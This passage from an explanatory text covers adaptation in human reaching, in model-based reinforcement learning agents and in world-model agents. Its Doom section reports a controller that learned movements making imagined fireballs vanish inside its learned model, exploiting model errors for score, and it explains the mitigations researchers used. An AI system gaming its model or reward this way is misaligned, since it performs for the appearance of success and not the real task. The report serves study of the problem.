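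The MH-96 used the slight oscillation of its control loop as a test signal. The oscillation showed whether the gain was too high even when the pilot held the stick still, but only while the loop stayed close to instability and no larger signal hid the oscillation.

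## People reaching through a force field

People, like flight controllers, have to cope when the same command produces a different movement. An arm behaves differently when the hand picks up a hammer, and a child's arm grows longer and heavier. In the cursor-tracking experiments, people cancelled hidden disturbances without practice, but those disturbances changed slowly. A quick reach takes only about half a second, and because people react with a delay, feedback can correct only part of the movement.

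Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, studied what people do instead. Eight people held the handle of a robot arm and moved a cursor to a series of targets, each 10 centimetres from the last. With the robot's motors off, their hands moved in nearly straight lines. The researchers then had the robot push on the hand with a force that depended on its velocity:

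Fx = −10.1 vx − 11.2 vy

Fy = −11.2 vx + 11.1 vy

Here x points to the right and y away from the body, with velocities in metres per second and forces in newtons. If the hand moves right at 0.4 metres per second, the robot pushes it left with 4.0 newtons and towards the body with 4.5. The force is zero when the hand is still, so people could not tell whether the field was on until they moved.

At first the force pushed the hand well off course. The hand slowed and then hooked back towards the target, even when the researchers hid the cursor during the reach. A simulated arm with springy muscles made similar hooks when it was set to move in a straight line and had no information about the force. The hooks may therefore come from the arm's mechanics rather than a deliberate second movement.

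Each person then made 1,000 reaches, with the force on for about nine in ten of them. Their paths gradually straightened, although nobody had told them to move in straight lines. By the end, many said they no longer felt the force.

### Why the after-effects suggest a learned model

On the other reaches, which the researchers chose at random, the robot left the force off, and the hand curved the opposite way. These errors, called after-effects, grew as people practised.

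An agent that only reacts to forces should move straight when there is no force, so the after-effects suggest that people were already pushing against a force they expected. The after-effects are also evidence against a simpler explanation, that people stiffened their arms by tensing opposing muscles. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi calculated that roughly tripling the arm's stiffness would almost straighten the paths, but a stiff arm would also move straight with the force off.

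When the researchers moved people so that they had to reach with the arm in a different posture, the after-effects appeared there too, so people had not simply memorised the force at each position and speed. They seemed to have learned the force in relation to their joints more than to directions in space. In the new posture, one participant's paths had a correlation of 0.91 with normal paths when the force kept its relation to the joints, and 0.62 when it kept its relation to the hand.

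Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi call what people learned an internal model. It converts a desired movement into the forces needed to produce it, whereas a world model predicts the movement that given forces will produce. Both require information about the force field.

If people learn to cancel the force, their after-effects should mirror their early errors. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022) tested this in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* and found that the mirror pattern was either absent or much weaker than the models predicted. They suggest that people instead learn to aim at a shifted target. That would also leave an error when the force disappeared, so after-effects are better evidence that people have stored something than of what they have stored.

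### Learning from one reach to the next

A simple rule describes how the compensation x changes from one reach to the next. If f is the force and e the remaining error, then:

e(n) = f − x(n)

x(n+1) = a x(n) + b e(n)

The number a is the share of the compensation that the person retains, and b is the share of the error that they correct on the next reach. Like the adaptation laws for aircraft, the rule uses the direction of the error as well as its size.

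Suppose a = 0.98, b = 0.1 and f = 1. The compensation is 0 on the first reach, 0.1 on the second and 0.188 on the third. It stops growing when the person forgets as much as they learn on each reach:

0.02x = 0.1(1 − x), so x = 0.1/0.12 = 0.83

Compensation therefore settles at 83 per cent of the force, and more practice won't remove the remaining 17 per cent. If the force then disappears, the next reach has an error of −0.83, which is an after-effect. While the force stays off, compensation falls by 12 per cent per reach.

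### A fast and a slow process

People often learn a force faster the second time, even after they seem to have unlearned it. Researchers call this savings. This rule can't explain savings, because under it someone whose compensation has returned to 0 is back where they started. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) explains savings with two processes that learn from the same error and whose outputs are added together. The fast process learns more from each error than the slow one but forgets sooner.

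Suppose someone learns to compensate for a force and then briefly practises against the opposite force until the compensation is gone. This model predicts that if they keep reaching without any errors to learn from, the old compensation will come back by itself.

Smith and colleagues tested this with 14 people, who practised against a sideways force and then made 15 reaches against the opposite one. The robot then held each reach in a narrow channel, so the hand never strayed more than 0.6 millimetres sideways. The researchers measured how much compensation remained by how hard the hand pushed against the channel's walls. People soon began to push as if to counter the first force again. This spontaneous recovery grew over the first 10 to 20 reaches in the channel and then slowly faded.

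The values that best fit the data were a = 0.59 and b = 0.21 for the fast process, and a = 0.992 and b = 0.02 for the slow one. The table shows what the model predicts with these values if the first period of practice lasts until compensation levels off.

| Stage | Slow process | Fast process | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After practice with the first force | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| After 15 reaches with the opposite force | 0.27 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
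| After 1 reach in the channel | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| After 10 reaches in the channel | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| After 90 reaches in the channel | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The opposite force mainly changes the fast process, which then masks what the slow process has retained. In the channel, the fast process decays within a few reaches, and the earlier learning reappears.

The model explains savings in the same way. After four reaches with the opposite force, total compensation is close to 0, but the slow process still contributes 0.50. If the first force then returns, the model compensates for 65 per cent of it after three reaches, compared with 36 per cent the first time.

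Spontaneous recovery is the better evidence for the model, because neither a single-process model nor an earlier two-process model predicted it. Some of the fast process may be conscious. *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* (2023) describes experiments in which the cursor moved at an angle to the hand, and explains recovery in them as slow, unconscious learning that reappears when people stop deliberately aiming to one side.

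Savings is weaker evidence, since models without a fast and a slow process can produce it too. *Prospective errors determine motor learning* (2015) describes one such model. In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 neural networks to move a simulated arm, first without a force, then with one, then without it, and then with it again. The networks showed after-effects and, on average, savings, although they received no signal indicating whether the force was on.

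The period without the force was long enough to bring the networks' paths back to within 0.1 millimetres of their original course. In the two-rate model, about 300 ordinary reaches without the force would erase all but 0.2 per cent of the learning, leaving little to speed up relearning. In the networks, learning the force had shifted the activity that came before each movement, and part of this shift remained. Savings increased when the researchers increased the shift, and shrank or disappeared when they pushed the activity the other way. This shows one way a memory can survive without affecting behaviour, though the networks learned by a mathematical procedure that brains may not use.

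People don't always relearn faster. Sometimes they adapt less the second time, and *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* (2025) attributes this to interference from other experience.

The two-rate model is less able to explain how people learn two opposing forces together. Forano and Franklin (2020) point out in *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* that learning either force in the model would erase the other, yet people can learn both if a suitable cue indicates which to expect. They also found spontaneous recovery in people learning two forces, and took it as a sign that people have several fast processes as well as several slow ones.

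### Working out that the context has changed

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that people keep a separate memory for each context, such as a particular tool or force. People estimate how likely each context is from cues and the results of their movements. Each memory affects the movement in proportion to its context's probability, and errors change the memory in the same proportion. If no known context seems likely, the person starts a new memory.

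Suppose one memory calls for a push of 1 to the left and another for a push of 1 to the right. Someone who gives the left-push context a probability of 0.7 and the right-push context 0.3 will push left with a force of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Savings then comes partly from recognising an old force and recalling what worked against it, as practised users may do when a handle starts to work backwards. The theory also predicted "evoked recovery", in which a brief return of an old force brings back the compensation for it, and Heald and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment.

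A 2026 preprint on the *selection of sensorimotor memories under contextual uncertainty* tested whether people mix their memories or use only the most probable one. Participants learned to compensate for two opposing forces, and the direction of moving dots on a screen showed which force to expect. The researchers varied how many dots moved together. When participants reached before reporting the direction they had seen, they compensated only partially if fewer dots moved together. This is consistent with mixing memories, although choosing the wrong memory on some reaches would also lower the average compensation.

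People also rely on how often the context has changed. *Contextual Cues and Transition Statistics Drive Expression of Competing Motor Memories* (2025) reports that people who had trained with stable forces made little use of cues when the forces later began to switch often, and relied instead on the memory that had been more stable or more recent. People who had trained with frequent switches followed the cues accurately under either schedule.

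Two other experiments suggest limits to this kind of inference. *Hidden State Inference or Continuous Belief Updating during a Dynamic Visuomotor Skill* (2025) found that people intercepting a bouncing ball in virtual reality revised their expectations continuously and did not infer sudden changes of context. *Interference between Flexible and Adaptive Reaching Control* (2025) found that people adapted less to a force field when the robot also applied sudden extra loads, perhaps because the loads made the field harder to identify. The open-loop planner had the same difficulty when it mistook a disturbance for an error in its model.

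### Reorganisation in perceptual control theory

PCT explains learning by a process called reorganisation. *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) takes the idea from the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food although it cannot steer. The bacterium swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It delays the next tumble if the concentration of food is rising and tumbles sooner if the concentration is falling, so it travels further towards food than away from it.

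According to PCT, the settings of a person's control loops change in a similar way. Each setting keeps changing at its own steady rate while the error falls. When the error rises, all the settings start changing at new, random rates. This process requires no knowledge of what any setting does.

Suppose a robot pushes a person's hand sideways when the hand moves forward, and backwards when the hand moves sideways. Two settings, u and v, determine how hard the person's control loops push back in each case, and both must be 1 to cancel the force. The combined error is √((1 − u)² + (1 − v)²). Both settings start at 0, where the error is 1.41, and the table shows how they change over nine steps with three sets of random rates.

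| Step | Change in u and v | New u and v | Error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3, −0.2 | 0.3, −0.2 | 1.39 | Continue |
| 2 | +0.3, −0.2 | 0.6, −0.4 | 1.46 | New random rates |
| 3 | −0.1, +0.4 | 0.5, 0.0 | 1.12 | Continue |
| 4 | −0.1, +0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.85 | Continue |
| 5 | −0.1, +0.4 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.73 | Continue |
| 6 | −0.1, +0.4 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.82 | New random rates |
| 7 | +0.3, −0.1 | 0.5, 1.1 | 0.51 | Continue |
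| 8 | +0.3, −0.1 | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.20 | Continue |
| 9 | +0.3, −0.1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.14 | Continue |

None of the three sets of rates pointed straight at the solution, but the error still fell by 90%. Another step at the same rates would overshoot and raise the error to 0.45, so the changes need to shrink as the error shrinks.

The method can handle much larger problems. *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (Powers, 2009) describes a simulated arm with 14 control systems, one for each joint angle. At first every system affected all 14 joints, so the systems interfered with one another. Reorganisation adjusted the 196 settings until most of the unwanted connections had disappeared and each system controlled its own joint. It worked whether each system responded to its own error or to the combined error, but it was slightly faster when each used its own.

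Powers showed in simulation that a blind search can tune a complicated controller, but did not compare the simulation with data on how people learn. Gulrez and Mansell used fixed settings in their Atari controller and left reorganisation for future work.

### How PCT might explain the after-effects

Neither of Powers's essays on reorganisation discusses force fields or after-effects, and there may be no published PCT account of them, but the theory suggests an explanation. In the example, u and v end up at 1.1 and 0.9. If the robot stops pushing, these settings remain, so the next reaches go wrong in the opposite direction. Their combined error is √(1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.42, about as large as the error at the start. The person has stored settings that cancelled the force, without storing any prediction of it.

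This explanation also fits the finding that learning transfers to a new arm posture in terms of the joints, if reorganisation changes the connections between loops that control joint movements. The explanation would fail if reorganisation only raised the gain of existing loops, because higher gain, like a stiffer arm, would reduce the effect of the force but leave no after-effect.

The speed and direction of learning are harder for PCT to explain. The values Smith and colleagues fitted imply that people correct about 23 per cent of an error on the next reach. If their first changes were random, some people would push harder in the correct direction and others in the wrong one, and the average correction would be close to zero. An error to the right means that the hand needs a push to the left, but reorganisation uses only whether the error has risen or fallen, not its direction.

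Spontaneous recovery is also a problem for reorganisation, which should stop when there is no error. People's compensation kept changing while the channel held their sideways error near zero. A defender of PCT could reply that people still felt the walls of the channel, so they may have been controlling some other perception that was off target, but this would need to be tested by experiment. Reorganisation may better explain how babies first gain control of their arms, because Powers wanted a process that could work before a child had any skills or knowledge.

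## Mazes that change after the agent has learned them

People who reach through a force field feel its effect on every reach, so they always get the data they need to correct their compensation. An agent in a larger environment gets data only on the places it visits. If something changes elsewhere, its model becomes wrong without producing any prediction error, and the agent may never find out.

In 1990, Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested this with a family of agents called Dyna. A Dyna agent learns from real steps and also from steps that it simulates in its own model. The version called Dyna-Q keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. It repeats four steps:

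1. Take a real action a in state s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Update the estimate: Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).
3. Record in the model that a in s led to r and s′.
4. Pick several states and actions, look up their results in the model, and make the same update for each.

Here α sets the size of each correction, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

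The simulated steps quickly update the values of earlier actions after a real step changes the value of a later one. Suppose the only reward is 1, for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.95. When the agent first reaches the goal, the real step raises only the value of the last action. Simulated steps then raise the value of the action before it towards 0.95, the one before that towards 0.90, and so on. In a six-by-nine grid maze, a related agent called Dyna-AHC, with 100 simulated steps for each real one, usually took the shortest path by its fourth trip.

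### A blocked path and a new shortcut

Sutton changed the maze after the agents had learned it. In the first experiment, a short path led through a gap in a wall. After 1,000 steps, he closed the gap and opened another, which gave a longer path. In the second experiment, only a long path was available at first. After 3,000 steps, he added a shortcut and left the long path open.

When the short path closes, the agent's model still predicts that it can walk through the gap. The agent goes there and bumps into the wall, which corrects the model at once. Simulated steps then lower the values of the squares that led to the gap. Over 50 runs, the Dyna-Q agents reliably found the other path after about 800 steps. They probably spent most of those steps finding the new gap, because their models still had a wall there. They found it only because they no longer had a path to follow and so wandered.

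Dyna-AHC got almost no reward after the change, although it learned the same kind of model. It stores its policy separately from its value estimates, so correcting the model may not have changed its behavior enough.

The shortcut is a harder problem, and neither Dyna-AHC nor ordinary Dyna-Q found it. The model predicts a wall where the shortcut now is, so the agent has no reason to go there and never gets the data that would correct the model. More planning doesn't help, because it uses the same wrong model. The agent also keeps getting the reward it expects from the long path, so nothing it experiences contradicts the model.

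Occasional random moves would rarely have helped the agent find the shortcut. Suppose an agent makes a random move one time in ten, with four directions equally likely. The chance of a random move in any particular direction is then 0.025 per step. If the shortcut is seven moves off the agent's usual path, the chance of making those seven moves in a row is 0.025⁷, or about six in a trillion.

When an agent's model is too optimistic about a place, the agent goes there and discovers the mistake, but when the model is too pessimistic, the agent stays away and the error can persist indefinitely. Flight engineers deal with the same difficulty by using persistent excitation, which means varying the control inputs enough to gather the data needed to correct the model.

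### A bonus for actions the agent has not tried lately

Sutton solved the shortcut problem with a version called Dyna-Q+. It treats each action as if it earned an extra reward of

κ√τ

where τ is the number of real steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant.

Suppose the agent is next to the new opening, 20 steps from the goal by the path it knows. With γ = 0.95, that path is worth 0.95¹⁹, or 0.377. In the model, walking into the wall wastes one step, which reduces the value to 0.358. The bonus must make up the difference of 0.019. If κ is 0.001 and we ignore the bonuses for other actions, the bonus is large enough after about 360 steps, since 0.001 × √360 = 0.019. After 3,000 steps it is 0.055, almost three times what is needed. The agent then tries the wall, gets through, and corrects its model.

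The agent is usually elsewhere in the maze, but simulated steps pass the bonus back from square to square as they would a real reward, so walking to the wall to test it also becomes attractive.

Dyna-Q+ was the only agent to find the shortcut. It also coped with the blocked path and learned the original paths faster than the others. But it collected slightly less reward than ordinary Dyna-Q in the 3,000 steps before the shortcut opened, because it kept testing walls that hadn't moved. Sutton expected it to do worse in the long run in a maze that never changes. Halving κ in the example would make the agent wait four times as long, about 1,400 steps, before testing the wall. A smaller κ wastes fewer steps but delays the discovery of a shortcut, so the best κ depends on how often the world changes.

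The formula also gives a solid outer wall the same bonus as a door that opens every day. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski instead calculated bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world. They compared the results with Dyna's in mazes with movable barriers. They treated exploration as a dual control problem, in which the agent must balance learning about the world against using what it already knows, and their method only approximates the ideal balance.

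### Testing whether an agent can use news of a local change

Dyna's model was a table with an entry for each action in each square. Later agents used neural networks to learn models from camera images, for which no such table is possible. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a task called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) to test how well these agents adapt to a change. The task places the agent right next to the change, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.

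The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can't leave once it has entered. Training has three phases:

1. The agent learns the whole environment.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, and the agent starts every attempt inside the zone, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent again learns from the whole environment, with the reward at T1 still 1.

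An agent that plans well with a good model should head for T2 from the start of phase 3. It has seen that T1 is now worth only 1, and it learned in phase 1 how to reach T2.

The change is local, but it reverses the best direction of travel from nearly every square in the researchers' 25 by 4 grid. With a discount factor of 0.97, doubling a reward makes up for about 23 steps of delay. In phase 1, T1 is therefore the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, the same rule holds with T1 and T2 swapped.

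van Seijen and colleagues measured an agent's regret by adding up the training steps in phase 3, weighted by the share of test runs that failed to reach T2 in time. On the grid, an agent with a table for a model and thorough planning had a regret of 0. Two model-free agents, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, had regrets of about 14,900 and 39,500 steps.

They also tested MuZero, a DeepMind agent that had set records on Atari games, on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. Its best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero therefore made some use of its model but was well short of ideal. PlaNet, which searches for good sequences of actions in a learned model, couldn't learn the task at all and so got no score. The researchers suspected that the goals, 80 to 120 steps away, were too far for it.

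Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They checked only whether the agent came close to the best possible result during phase 2, from starting points all over the environment. Their task was to move a simulated arm with two joints to one of two targets. PlaNet and DreamerV2, which trains its policy on experience simulated in its model, both learned phase 1 but failed phase 2.

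### Planning in the wrong places and predicting too far at once

Wan and colleagues traced some failures to how agents plan. They compared two agents on a small grid, both with a one-step model that predicts the result of a single action. The agent that adapted updated the value of a randomly chosen square after each real step. The other updated only the square it was on, and because it was always inside the zone in phase 2, its values for the rest of the grid never changed. MuZero has a similar weakness because it updates its values only for states on paths it has followed.

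Another cause is a model that predicts several steps at once. Such a model takes only the current state and the next action as inputs, so its predictions depend on what the agent usually does afterwards. In phase 1 the agent usually heads for T1, so if it takes one step towards T2, its next step normally brings it back. A two-step model therefore learns that a step towards T2 leaves the agent where it started, and it still predicts this after T2 becomes the better goal.

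The table gives the regrets that van Seijen and colleagues found for such models on their grid, in thousands of training steps.

| Steps predicted at once | New task only | After learning the old task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The five-step model was the best of the three when the agent learned the new task from scratch. But experience of the old task didn't help the five-step model at all, though it almost eliminated the one-step model's regret.

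A partly repaired agent can do worse than one that hasn't detected the change. In phase 2 of the test by Wan and colleagues, the model-free agent kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. The agents with unsuitable models or planning mostly moved back and forth between the two ends and collected no reward.

### Old data in the replay memory

The failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 came more from their training data. A neural network that trains only on recent experience tends to lose what it learned about other places, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Agents therefore keep past steps in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. When the memory is full, they delete the oldest steps.

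After a change, some of the stored data are wrong. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 with a large memory still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2, when the true reward was 1. A network that learns the average would predict 2.5 if half of its samples from T1 came from before the change. In general, if a share p of them is old, the average is

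4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

At equal distances, T1 will therefore seem better than T2 as long as more than a third of the samples from T1 are old.

A small memory discards the old data sooner, but it also loses the data on everything outside the zone. With a small memory, DreamerV2 predicted the new reward at T1 correctly but no longer predicted a reward at T2. Wan and colleagues had seen the same thing when they emptied the memory at the moment of the change. Methods such as the one in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, which discards all earlier experience when it detects a sudden change, could have the same problem. Discarding everything makes sense if the whole environment has changed, but after a local change most of the discarded data would still have been correct.

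Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed deleting old data only near the new data. When the agent stores a new step, it looks for stored steps that began in similar states. If the number of these has reached a set limit, it deletes the oldest. With a limit of 100 steps per neighbourhood, for example, 100 new steps near T1 would replace all the old ones there and leave the data on T2 untouched.

To judge which states are near each other, the agent first moves around at random. It then trains a network to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to other states. Two states can therefore count as far apart even if their camera images look alike.

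With this memory, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all adapted. In an eight-by-eight grid that the agent saw as an image, about 25,600 stored steps were enough. Ordinary memories failed at every size from 25,600 to 1.8 million steps. The two largest let the agent perform almost perfectly for a while, but it got worse again as data from the zone displaced the rest.

The researchers tested only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. If a wall moved, the distances between states would change, and the agent would have to relearn them. Local forgetting also works only after the agent has seen the change, so it wouldn't have helped Sutton's agents find the shortcut. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of the LoCA test, one with random rewards and one in which the effects of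 actions change as well.

### Models that only have to get the values right

In these experiments, the old data made the model predict reward incorrectly. But some agents' models were never meant to be accurate in every respect. A driving agent doesn't need to predict the shapes of clouds. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues turned this idea into the principle of value equivalence, under which a model only has to give the right values for the policies being considered.

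To define it, take a policy and a function V that gives the value of each state. One step of planning calculates a new value for state s:

expected reward + γ × expected V(next state)

Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result with both models in every state, for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a small, simple model can meet this condition for a restricted set even if it would simulate the environment poorly.

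Suppose pressing a button takes a robot to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The red room is worth 0, the blue room is worth 10, and a green room elsewhere is worth 5. A model that always predicts the green room is wrong about where the robot will go, but it gives the right expected value for pressing the button, because 5 is the average of 0 and 10.

MuZero uses a model of this kind. It turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and predicts how each action will change that state. From each hidden state it also predicts a reward, a value and a policy. Training compares these predictions with the real rewards and with the results of MuZero's own search, but never compares a hidden state with a real observation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes MuZero's importance to this focus on what matters for planning. With this model,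 MuZero achieved superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a series of actions with the true total. The predictions became less accurate as the tested policy differed more from the one that had collected the training data. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate unfamiliar policies, which limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does.

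MuZero can still play well because its search mostly stays with familiar actions. At each point in the search it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the action's estimated value, P is the probability that MuZero's policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any action at that point, and c is about 1.25. After 100 tries of other actions, an untried action with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 6.3, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only about 0.13. The search therefore rarely relies on the least accurate parts of the model.

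In the experiments, MuZero did much better with search than when it acted directly on its policy network. He et al. warn that this doesn't prove the model is good, because the search also uses a separate estimate of each position's value. They suspect that learning the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a better internal representation of the game.

### When the agent's task changes

Value equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and values, so it can fail when the task changes. Suppose the blue room's value drops from 10 to 2, while the button works as before and the rooms stay where they are. Pressing the button is now worth 1 on average, but the model that predicts the green room still gives 5. An agent whose model predicted the red and blue rooms correctly would only have to update the blue room's value.

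MuZero has a similar problem in the LoCA test. Once the reward at T1 has fallen, the best policy heads for T2, which MuZero had mostly learned to avoid. Its model is probably less accurate for that policy, and its policy network steers the search away from T2. The results of van Seijen and colleagues fit this explanation. In one set of runs, making the search consider more varied first actions cut MuZero's regret from 5,900 to 2,200 steps. Increasing the variation further raised the regret again, and at much higher levels MuZero no longer learned the correct policy.

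*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the related criticism that value equivalence does not ensure that a model ranks all policies correctly. An agent may then choose a policy that looks good only because of an error in the model. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring the model to give correct values for more policies and tasks, but the model must then represent more of the real environment. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent that can achieve many different goals must have accurate knowledge of how its world responds.

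A model that predicts whole observations isn't enough either. PlaNet and DreamerV2 have such models, but both failed the LoCA test until researchers changed the agents' replay memories. To cope with a new task, an agent needs correct data on places it no longer visits, and it must also revise its plans for those places.

All three agents date from 2019 and 2020, so newer agents may not share their failures. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, did poorly after the rule changes in *STORI*, but that test doesn't show how well an agent would recover with more training. The agents with memory that Yamin and colleagues tested in a two-version grid did better. But they had trained on both versions, whereas Sutton's agents had to find a path that had never been open before.

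## A game agent trained inside its own learned model

A Dyna agent corrects its model when it hits an unexpected wall in the real environment. An agent that trains only inside its model gets no such correction, so errors in its favour can last throughout training, and it may learn a policy that depends on them. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem with the video game Doom in *World Models* (2018).

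In their version of the game, monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player dodges by moving left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a maximum of 2,100, or about a minute. The game counts as solved if an agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 attempts. Ha and Schmidhuber built their agent in four steps:

1. An agent that acted at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded its actions and what it saw.
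2. A neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Its inputs were the current numbers, the action and a memory of the game so far.
4. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable values learned to play inside the world model. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many versions of it and kept developing the ones that survived longest there.

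The controller did not play the real game until this training was over.

### Fireballs that went out

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some of the imagined games. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. The trick worked only in the model, because such movements have no effect on the monsters in the real game.

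Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for this. A controller that searches for high scores tends to reach situations unlike those in the training data, where the model is often wrong. The controller also received the model's memory as an input, so it could learn how its movements changed that memory. A human player would have a similar advantage if they could read and influence the variables inside the game's software.

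Feedback does not solve this problem. In the real game, the Doom controller acted in a closed loop, seeing every new image and responding to it. But training had selected its responses for the model's world, in which fireballs go out. A thermostat's designer makes sure that its responses reduce the error, whereas the controller's responses came from the model, so the model's mistakes became part of the feedback rule.

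### Adding randomness to the model

The researchers made the trick harder by making the model more random. The model assigns probabilities to what could happen next and draws one outcome. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes these probabilities, usually by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing. The chance rises to 16 per cent at τ = 1.3, but falls to 1.2 per cent at τ = 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

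The table gives the average number of steps that controllers survived after training at each temperature, with the standard deviation between attempts.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
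| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers achieved nearly perfect scores in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller could score well without exploiting the model or learning to dodge. The disappearing fireballs are a different failure, because they depended on how the controller moved.

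A higher temperature helps with both failures. The monsters fire again, and a trick that needs a precise series of movements works less reliably when the model's responses vary. But too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from, and at a temperature of 1.30 the agent's score in the real game fell. Engineers who design a controller to tolerate a range of model errors accept a similar loss of performance.

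The controllers that scored highest in the model did worst in the real game, so scores in the model don't help in choosing the temperature. The researchers found the best setting by testing controllers in the real game.

This method makes the errors harder to exploit but doesn't correct them. For more difficult games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the trained controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again in the improved model. If the controller tried to make fireballs disappear in the real game, the recordings would show them still coming, so training on them would correct the errors the controller had exploited. Ha and Schmidhuber didn't need the loop for Doom because one round was enough to solve the game.

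### How small errors grow

An imagined game of 2,100 steps has another weakness. The model starts from its own previous prediction at every step, so each error affects the later predictions. Researchers call this compounding error. Suppose the model adds a new error of at most ε at each step, and any existing error in the state becomes L times as large by the next step. After H steps the total error is at most

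ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

The table shows this limit for ε = 0.01.

| L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

The error levels off if L is below 1, because old errors fade as new ones arrive, and grows exponentially if L is above 1. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found this pattern in neural networks trained to predict simple simulated systems. The error soon levelled off for stable systems, but it increased sharply as the systems approached instability and became too large to plot for unstable ones. The system's behaviour affected the error more than the way the researchers trained the networks.

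Lambert and colleagues gave the networks the series of actions in advance, but an agent that responds to the imagined states can reduce the growth of errors. For example, with L = 1.1, a policy that pushes the state back by 0.3 times its deviation at each step lowers L to 0.8, and the error never exceeds 0.05. A model may therefore be reliable over many steps for a policy that keeps the system steady, but not for one that lets it drift.

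### The simulation lemma

Prediction errors matter to an agent only if they change the value of its policies. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits that change. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states, for any state and action. The discount factor γ determines the effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99, for example, h is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, the value of any policy in the model differs from its real value by at most

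δ h (h − 1)

The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because over a longer horizon the model can make more errors and each error can affect more reward. If the model's reward predictions are also off by up to ε_R, the limit rises by ε_R h.

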